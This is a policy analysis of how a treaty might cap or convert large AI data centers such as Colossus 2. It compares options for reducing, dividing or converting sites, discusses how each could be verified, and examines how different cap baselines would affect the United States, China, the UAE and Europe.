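The 475,000 H100e above the cap at Colossus 2 would earn $1.1 billion a month at a rent of about $2,400 per H100e, the rate implied by Measured AI's estimate of Anthropic's share of the Memphis sites. SpaceXAI would recover most of that income if it could install the chips elsewhere, but they need about 400 MW of IT power. Colossus 1 is well under the cap, but its present chips already use all of its 340 MW.

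Under a cap of 100,000 H100e, SpaceXAI would have to remove 1.375 million H100e of chips, enough to fill 14 other sites of about 84 MW each. The owners of about 30 sites would be looking for similar locations at the same time, so many of the chips could sit in storage for years.

A facility cap doesn't limit the total number of chips, so the excess could be moved to other sites. That would reduce what SpaceXAI could train in one place, but not its total computing capacity. Destroying the chips would reduce both, but replacing the computing equipment removed under the one-million cap would take over $10 billion at Epoch AI's standard cost, and the owner would almost certainly demand compensation. Selling the chips would recover some of their value, but a buyer could combine them with others in a country that hadn't signed the treaty.

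Inspectors would have to track the chips to their destination. The notes to MIRI's draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It warn that private citizens could assemble a hidden cluster from loose chips. Under the draft, governments would make a "reasonable effort" to monitor any sale of more than one H100e, but they would not have to register every chip. Each processor at Colossus 2 counts for about 2.5 H100e, so seven would exceed MIRI's threshold of 16 H100e. If 1% of the site's 190,000 processors went missing, whoever took them would have 4,750 H100e. At half of peak 8-bit speed, that is enough to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which the draft would prohibit, in two and a half days.

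Removing many chips from a site therefore calls for stricter records than MIRI proposes, with inspectors matching serial numbers at both ends of each shipment. Chips in storage should count toward the total of the site that stores them. Otherwise, the owner could comply by moving racks into storage in another room at the same site.

The site would be left with 400 MW of spare IT power and empty space that cost about $4.8 billion to build. Some of the spare power might only offset a shortage, since analysts expect the site to be 300 MW short from mid-2027. SpaceXAI could use the space for ordinary servers or sell surplus power to the grid. To keep the company from refilling the space with AI chips if the treaty collapsed, governments could require it to remove the unused chillers and transformers. Satellite images could confirm that the outdoor units were gone.

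Reinstalling stored chips would take long enough for others to notice. Epoch AI estimated a pace of about 50,000 processors in three months for Abilene. Four crews, each working at that pace, could return 190,000 processors to Colossus 2 in about three months if the power and cooling were still there. If the owner had destroyed the chips, it would have to order replacements, which the manufacturers could refuse to supply.

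### Converting a site under MIRI's treaty

Conversion limits what the chips can be used for, so the site can stay the same size. The treaty would have to either exempt converted sites from the cap or count only the chips that an owner could still use for training.

MIRI's consolidation rule would convert large data centers, which would stay in place and in private hands but be monitored and run only permitted work. *Article VII* of the draft, on If Anyone Builds It, lets the treaty's international agency limit the bandwidth and delay between chips so that inspectors can distinguish serving models from training them. Conversion could therefore include a form of division. The notes also recommend keeping AI chips apart from other computers to make monitoring easier. That would be difficult in Memphis, where several customers share the sites and the US government does classified work.

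If the agency could not be confident about what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. *The Closing Window* (2026) treats this as a last resort because the owner would lose all the income from serving models. At the rent Anthropic pays, the loss for Colossus 2 would be about $3.5 billion a month, three times the rent from the excess chips.

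Successful monitoring would preserve much of that income, which matters because the industry has already committed so much money. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Demand from customers could replace some of the lost demand for training, but suddenly moving so many chips to serving would probably lower prices.

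### Replacing training chips with inference-only chips

A more permanent conversion would change the chips themselves. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, published a working paper on a "hardwired pause" of about ten years in training new frontier models. Under such a pause, factories would stop making chips suitable for training and produce inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but restrict operations that training requires. Holliday told Nautilus that designers could also make the chips run only models that had passed safety standards.

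Some of these chips could have a particular model's weights built in. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that one such chip, the Taalas HC1, has ten times the performance of a GPU. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen, writing in Mint, acknowledge that chips like this have limited commercial appeal while developers replace their best models so often. A pause would remove that problem, but an owner who found a dangerous flaw in a built-in model might have to replace the chip to fix it.

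Production is easier to control than use because few companies can make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print them, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so a government could hardly move one in secret.

At an existing site, the owner would install inference-only chips as they became available and retire the old ones. Replacing all the computing equipment at Colossus 2 would cost about $32 billion if the new equipment cost as much per megawatt as today's. Inspectors could test samples of the new chips and compare deliveries with factory records. Once the old chips were gone, the owner would need another complete replacement to resume frontier training, which would take at least months and probably years.

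The transition is the weak point because, until the new chips arrive, governments have to find the old ones and check that nobody trains on them. Fithian thinks they could find most of them because chips are expensive and leave records of manufacture, sale and tax deductions. He also argues that an evader would need such a large share of the world's chips for so many months that it would be very hard to hide. But he acknowledges that the verification tools are still in development, and the authors expect evasion to become easier as training methods improve.

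They also warn that a pause might not last without a thorough census of existing chips, and that today's leading developers could become monopolists. Some research could continue at internationally governed sites, which they call scientific preserves, where chips capable of training would run declared projects. An existing large site might serve that purpose, though other governments would have to trust the country that could seize it not to do so.

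### Reallocating computing time

Owners could convert their sites sooner by keeping the present hardware and changing how they divide its computing time. In the AI Futures Project's example, outside customers and safety research would get 95% of that time, leaving 5% for research on new capabilities, or about 74,000 H100e at Colossus 2. In theory, this would restrict that research about as much as a cap of 100,000 H100e.

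Checking the split is harder. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen expect audited job logs to have a 6% error. If that means 6% of all computing time, the error at Colossus 2 would equal 88,500 H100e, more than a 5% limit would allow for capability research. The method is more convincing for their own example, which leaves 20% for that research.

A stricter version would allow capacity to be used only for outside customers and leave the rest idle. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares this with a pause that moves computing time from capability research to safety research. The customer-only version is easier to check, because safety research can look much like capability research. Lifland and colleagues would make companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety work, so that any company using it to improve its models would also help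 its competitors. They would start by giving safety research about 5% of computing time and raise that share only if the work seemed to improve safety without advancing capabilities much.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would also rather see resources moved away from the riskiest research than broad bans on new data centers. They are not certain that slowing AI would be worth the downsides even if it were done that way.

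Reallocation would be quick to start because changing an AI site's use requires only new software instructions. When SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic in 2026, the site's user changed without any new construction, and a tenant can switch its own chips between serving and training even faster. By contrast, the battlecruisers that became aircraft carriers in the 1920s needed years of shipyard work.

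### When running a model is part of training

The hardest objection to conversion is that a site that only runs models can still do much of the work of reinforcement learning, now a major part of AI training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, such as fixing a program, and a grader scores them. The developer then adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so a converted site could still do it.

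The effect on a facility cap could be large. If one site updates the weights and converted sites produce all the attempts, the total computing capacity available for the run is:

Total capacity = capacity for updating weights ÷ (1 − share of computation spent on attempts)

Suppose, for illustration, that producing attempts takes 80% of the computation. A site with 100,000 H100e could then update the weights while converted sites with another 400,000 H100e produced the attempts, making the run five times as large as the cap seems to allow. Slow links between the sites would not prevent this, because the attempts are mostly text and the sites producing them could receive new weights every ten minutes or so instead of at every step.

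A ban on training at converted sites would therefore have to cover the data that leaves them. Lifland and colleagues point out that a company could have a customer generate the attempts and send them back, or could store data during a pause and use it afterwards. They propose that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on records of their customers' use. Auditors would work inside the companies with access similar to employees', and interviews with whistleblowers could supplement their checks. These rules would make cheating riskier, but stored data would remain useful if the treaty ended.

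Technical checks are not ready to replace that trust. The Alignment Forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets out three, at least one of which its author would want before relying on inference-only rules:

- proof that accounts for more than 95% of a chip's computation;
- memory wipes every few minutes, which would erase a training run's progress;
- recomputing a model's answers on other machines, with under 0.01% of the output left as room for hidden data.

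The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. Even the first standard would leave up to 74,000 H100e unexplained at Colossus 2, enough to repeat the Grok 4 run in under 80 days. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic and expects reliable checks on data centers within a few years if governments make a serious effort. They would need to install special verification hardware and build a data center that all parties trusted to process confidential records.

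Better checks at declared sites would still miss secret ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that inference needs relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster to be confident that nobody was using AI for forbidden research. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds that limits on training matter less once dangerous models exist. Conversion would then leave the most dangerous capacity in place, because the converted sites could run those models at huge scale.

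The reinforcement-learning objection applies less to inference-only chips with built-in weights. These chips could still generate attempts from the old model, but they could not load each improved version, so they would be much less useful for this kind of training. Chips that accept new weights would not have this limitation unless they also checked that the weights were approved.

Allowing converted sites to grow could also make a pause in AI development harder to sustain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause development while their computing capacity keeps increasing. As capacity grows, a secret project could pass the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other country less time to respond. In one example, the agreement remains sustainable for just under 19 months. This result depends on the model's assumptions, but it is a good reason to freeze the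 size of converted sites, even if their owners want to add chips only to serve customers.

### Choosing among the options

Under a cap of one million H100e, the best choice is to remove chips from the sites above it. Only two running sites would exceed the cap in January 2027, and inspectors could check compliance by counting the chips. Dividing the sites instead would leave SpaceXAI able to repeat today's largest training runs. The owner could cut the network first, as a temporary measure, and move the excess chips over the following months.

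Under a cap of 100,000 H100e, reducing sites would displace too many chips to be practical at first. Converting them would preserve more of the services people use, but governments would need to monitor the sites intrusively and accept that some training could continue unnoticed. The table shows how each option would apply to Colossus 2 under a cap of one million H100e.

| | Division | Reduction | Conversion |
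|---|---|---|---|
| Main step | Split the network into two parts | Remove about 190,000 processors | Keep the chips but restrict them to permitted work |
| Loss to the owner | Downtime and the largest training runs | $1.1 billion a month until the chips run elsewhere, or over $10 billion of equipment if destroyed | Training, or about $3.5 billion a month if the chips must be off |
| How inspectors check | Cable inspections and traffic meters | Serial numbers at both ends of each shipment | Job logs, auditors and technical checks still in development |
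| Time to undo | Days to weeks | About three months if stored on site, longer if destroyed | Minutes to days with the present chips, months to years with inference-only chips |
| Main weakness | Training over slow links | Chips that go missing or reappear at other sites | Reinforcement learning that looks like ordinary use |

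## Which countries have sites above a cap, and how does that shape negotiations?

In December 2026, the only two sites above one million H100e, Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene, were in the United States. The first in another country should be Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which Epoch AI expects to reach two million in January 2028. China's largest known site has 123,000 H100e, a twelfth as many as Colossus 2. A treaty that froze each country's largest site at its present size would preserve that gap, while one that capped every country at the size of the largest American site would let China close it.

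### Sites by country

The next table counts the sites above each of three levels in December 2026 and at the end of March 2028. It starts from Epoch AI's June 2026 list and uses newer estimates where they exist. The American counts for 2028 are minimums, because the list gives no interim dates for several sites due to finish at the end of that year.

| Country | Above 100,000, now | Above 100,000, 2028 | Above 500,000, now | Above 500,000, 2028 | Above 1 million, now | Above 1 million, 2028 |
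|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 29 | At least 40 | 6 or 7 | At least 14 | 2 | 9 |
| Malaysia | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Portugal | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next table lists the foreign sites included in these counts, along with some smaller ones. The figures for the largest Chinese site come from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*.

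| Site | Country | Chip owner or user | H100e, December 2026 | H100e, March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | Undisclosed | 490,000 | 490,000 |
| DayOne Kempas | Malaysia | Undisclosed | 340,000–500,000 | No projection |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | China | Possibly ByteDance | 123,000 | 388,000 |
| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | Oracle | 84,000 | 84,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | Huawei | 81,000 | 141,000 |
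| Huawei Wuhu | China | Huawei | 53,000 | 151,000 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | Alibaba | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| Start Campus, Sines | Portugal | Nscale, for Microsoft | 32,000 | 470,000 |
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | Probably G42, for OpenAI | 0, with 253,000 due this month | 2,021,000 |

The range for Kempas is calculated from the 422 MW that AIAIAI.FYI lists for the site. AIAIAI.FYI doesn't name the site's chips, so the calculation assumes they are about as efficient as those at Colossus 1 or Colossus 2. Nusajaya and Sines fall short of 500,000 by much less than Epoch AI's margin of error, so a cap at that level could affect three foreign countries in 2028 instead of one.

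The projection for Abu Dhabi is weak. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, the latest high-resolution image is from November 2025 and shows two partly built buildings, with no clear sign of the other eight that a gigawatt would need. Limits on chip exports could also delay the site. Reported export agreements would let G42 (an Emirati AI company), Oracle, or the two together buy 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The first two buildings would use about one year's quota. Nvidia's next chip, the R200, performs 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8 bits, or 8.8 H100e, so a second year's quota would add about 880,000 H100e. If a single quota covers the whole site, the site would have about 1.1 million H100e in January 2028, not two million. It would still be the first site outside the United States to pass a million.

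Total computing capacity is also concentrated in the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, reports that the United States had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025. It also reports that the European Union had less than 5% of high-performance AI computing capacity, and that all of Europe's major reported AI sites together seemed to have less capacity than New Carlisle. The American share may have changed since then. Nusajaya, for example, grew from 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026.

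### How much outsiders know about Chinese sites

Epoch AI's database consists mostly of American sites. Its analysts include smaller sites abroad than in the United States to improve the balance. But permits are harder to find abroad, and Chinese substations are often inside buildings, where they don't appear in satellite images.

The best-documented Chinese site is Horinger. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI published a study that put Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's. Epoch AI's newer figure for Colossus 2 lowers that to 5.5%. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the analysts measured the cooling equipment on four buildings, three of them running, and estimated that it could support 286 MW. That falls between the capacities of the backup generators (230 MW) and the substation (304 MW), so the power estimate is fairly solid.

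The number of chips is less certain, because the analysts inferred it from Huawei's sales and the usual delay before installation. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The study concluded that China's sites are short of chips, not electricity, and that the gap with the United States will narrow but not close this decade.

Estimates for other Chinese sites can change greatly. Zhangbei's June estimate, which would have made it China's largest site, was about four times the current estimate in Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*. The estimate for Bayin Ulanqab is so close to 100,000 that the true figure could be above or below it.

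Analysts may also have missed large sites. The four Chinese sites in the table have about 289,000 H100e between them. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* estimated China's total at 2.5 to 2.8 million. A later estimate by the Institute for Progress, reported in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, was 4.6 million, including about a million that Chinese companies rent from foreign cloud services. The four sites have 8 to 12% of the total, excluding rented chips. The rest could be spread over many small sites or include a few large ones that nobody outside China has identified.

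Even very large Chinese projects may have modest computing capacity. The AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia that could eventually reach a gigawatt, according to TechNode (2026). Each chip is equivalent to about half an H100, so the order comes to about 81,000 H100e, and the company reportedly plans to use the chips only for inference. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that the site would begin operating in late 2027 or early 2028 and that DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

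### Who gains under each baseline

Negotiators could base each country's cap on its own largest site or apply one cap to all countries. The table shows the largest site each of three countries could have at the end of March 2028, given their construction plans. For the freeze, we assume that the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi will have opened on time. The last column shows the American lead after both countries build up to their limits.

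| Rule | United States | China | UAE | US lead over China, March 2028 | US lead at the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 4.14 million | 388,000 | 2.02 million | 10.7 times | No limits |
| Freeze at each country's maximum | 1.475 million | 123,000 | 253,000 | 12 times | 12 times |
| Equal ceiling at the US maximum | 1.475 million | 388,000 | 1.475 million | 3.8 times | None |
| Equal ceiling of 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | None | None |
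| Freeze, but with at least 500,000 for everyone | 1.475 million | 388,000 | 500,000 | 3.8 times | 3 times |

#### A freeze at each country's maximum

A freeze would benefit the United States most. At the cautious speeds assumed earlier for 100-day runs, the largest American site could repeat the Grok 4 training run in 10 days, while China's largest would need 119. The United States would give up Hyperion's planned size but keep a slightly larger lead than it would have without a cap. American sites well below the national maximum, such as New Carlisle, could also keep growing. Countries with no large site would have almost no allowance.

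In December 2025, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposed using export controls to keep China's total AI computing capacity at 10% of the American level, according to ChinaTalk. Unlike export controls, a treaty would need China's consent, and China would have little reason to sign one that made its disadvantage permanent.

#### An equal ceiling at the American maximum

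At first, a ceiling of 1.475 million H100e would restrict only the United States and the UAE, even though it sounds neutral. Hyperion would have to stop at about a third of its planned size, while China could finish everything analysts know it is building. If China's largest site kept growing at the rate projected for Bayin Ulanqab, a factor of about 1.9 a year, it would reach the ceiling in autumn 2029.

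Chip supply could slow that. A site of 1.475 million H100e would need about 1.9 million Ascend 910Cs, and ChinaTalk put Huawei's 2026 output of that chip at 300,000 to 600,000. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that the company could not meet even Chinese demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

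American export policy could change this faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 could let China build some of the world's largest AI data centers. An H200 is as fast as an H100 at 8-bit precision, so those chips would fill two sites the size of Colossus 2. Since January, the US government has considered applications to export the H200 under certain conditions, ServerNews reports.

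The choice for American negotiators therefore depends on how long they expect China's chip shortage to last. If it lasts a decade, an equal ceiling would constrain the United States heavily and China hardly at all. If China gets enough chips within a few years, its ample electricity would let it build quickly, and a ceiling it had already accepted would be valuable to the United States.

#### An equal ceiling well below the maximum

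A cap of 100,000 H100e would require about 29 American sites to shrink, compared with two in Malaysia and one in China. The Chinese site, Bayin Ulanqab, would lose about 23,000 H100e, while Colossus 2 in the United States would lose 1.375 million. Under a cap of 300,000 H100e, no known Chinese site would have to shrink, and the largest could more than double in size.

China would gain the most from either level, but less than the table suggests. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much capacity for training AI as China, and American companies could keep that advantage by spreading their chips over many sites. China also has experience with dispersed computing. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a national network, launched in 2022, that pools computing power across the country much like an electrical grid. That experience may not help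 much with frontier models, because training one model across many sites is harder than distributing ordinary jobs among them.

#### Room for latecomers

A compromise would cap site size in each country at that of its largest existing site or at 500,000 H100e, whichever is higher. No American site would have to shrink. China could build a site four times as large as its largest today, and Malaysia and Portugal could carry out their known plans. The UAE would have to limit its planned site to a quarter of the intended size. Since the largest American site would still be three times the size allowed in China, China might demand that the United States come down to 500,000 H100e over several years.

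An allowance for new large sites has the drawback of giving more governments sites capable of large training runs. A site of 500,000 H100e could perform 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, over three times the compute used to train Grok 4. People who support a cap because they consider large sites dangerous would find it hard to defend allowing new ones.

Foreign companies could also rent capacity built under a latecomer's allowance. OpenAI is to use the site in Abu Dhabi, and Microsoft uses the one in Sines. The Institute for Progress expects Chinese companies to rent 2.8 million H100e abroad by the end of 2027. The treaty would need a rule on foreign tenants, and inspectors would need to know who those tenants were. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't currently know how China uses computing power without something like a requirement for cloud companies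 to identify their customers.

The choice of baseline also affects what governments would declare. Under a freeze, a country would gain by overstating the size of its largest site, because the declared size becomes its limit, while under a low equal ceiling it would gain by hiding sites. If China declared a site of 300,000 H100e that no outsider had noticed, its limit under a freeze would be 2.4 times as high as the limit in the table. Inspectors would therefore have to count the chips before the parties agreed on the numbers.

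### What governments and companies want

Of the main American and Chinese positions in late 2026, only Senator Sanders's data center bill bears directly on the size of sites. The others concern AI models or the general pace of AI development.

President Trump rejected a slowdown on the weekend of 12–13 September, saying that America must stay ahead of China (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). By that reasoning, the same ceiling for both countries would be the hardest kind of cap for him to accept. A freeze would preserve the lead but would also stop the largest American projects.

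At the BRICS summit in New Delhi that same weekend, President Xi Jinping proposed a China-led open-source AI network for developing economies. (BRICS is a group of large emerging economies.) The proposal does not concern data center size, but China presents itself as a partner of developing countries and would find it awkward to accept a freeze that left most of them with nothing. It therefore seems more likely to favor an equal ceiling or room for latecomers.

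The United States and China have a forum where they could discuss limits. Axios reported in September that they had agreed to an AI dialogue. The American announcement also included a channel for AI incidents, but no limit on hardware.

Dario Amodei, whose September essay called for slower progress at the frontier, conceded that the United States and China might not be able to agree on a limit they could verify, according to Hsiao. In his second essay, published on 30 November, he rejected a full pause, partly because of the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first. Common Dreams reports that he also wants independent evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block unsafe models. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. None of these measures would limit the size of a site, although a delay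 frees its capacity for other work.

Critics doubt both the plan and Anthropic's commitment to it. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with many of the proposals but said the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would restrict the government's power to block dangerous models. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that regulating models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model could become. Their argument could support a limit on hardware, which inspectors can measure without assessing the models' danger.

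On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the same limits for all developers until researchers can better understand and monitor AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he would base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He gave no initial number or starting date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea.

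Unlike a facility cap, a perplexity limit would not loosen as training methods improved, because a developer with a better method would reach the limit with less computation. But satellites cannot measure perplexity, so other governments would need access to the models or would have to trust the developers' own tests. Either would be harder to arrange between rival countries than among companies in one country.

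The export ban in Sanders's data center bill would put pressure on other countries, especially the UAE, because Stargate UAE depends on Nvidia's chips. The ban would presumably also end H200 exports to China. Sanders's superintelligence bill, introduced in September, concerns models and would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

### The Gulf and Europe

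After the United States, the UAE has the most to lose from a high cap. Stargate UAE is part of a campus that its developers hope to expand to 5 GW, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). At the computing capacity per gigawatt that Epoch AI expects there, a 5 GW campus would have about 10 million H100e, almost seven times as much as the largest US site today.

The UAE also builds quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large AI data center there takes about 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Their estimate excludes delays from the war between the United States and Iran. Iran's military has threatened Stargate UAE. In their model of data center returns, a six-month delay and higher costs would put the UAE slightly behind the United States, and a longer war would drop it to sixth among the ten countries studied.

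In the same model, if American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The model doesn't include a size cap, but a cap that applied only to the United States and China could move the largest projects to those four countries, which suggests that their governments should take part in negotiations too.

European governments would lose little at first by accepting a cap near a million H100e, since no known European site comes close. A freeze would be much worse for them. The European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its AI Gigafactories, a program to support large computing sites, in June 2025. A year later it had not issued the formal call for proposals, and nobody had started building. France also plans a gigawatt-scale project. A freeze in December 2026 would leave Portugal with 32,000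 H100e at Sines, although Nscale expects to have almost 15 times as many there within a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to gain ground relative to authoritarian countries without speeding up the world's total construction. A ceiling that left room for European sites would suit that aim better than a freeze, provided it did not give China the same room.

### Local opposition in the United States

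Many Americans oppose large data centers for reasons unrelated to China. According to AIAIAI.FYI, 71% of respondents to a Gallup survey of 2–18 March 2026 opposed building AI data centers in their local area. The site also cites a Pew Research Center survey from July and August in which 54% said data centers were mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January. Congress may also examine AI companies more closely after the Democrats' victories in November's midterm elections.

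These surveys did not include questions about an international cap, and people who dislike a nearby data center might not support a cap. A facility cap could even bring data centers to more communities. Meta would need three sites to install the chips it plans for Hyperion under a cap of 1.475 million H100e, and 42 sites under a cap of 100,000 H100e.
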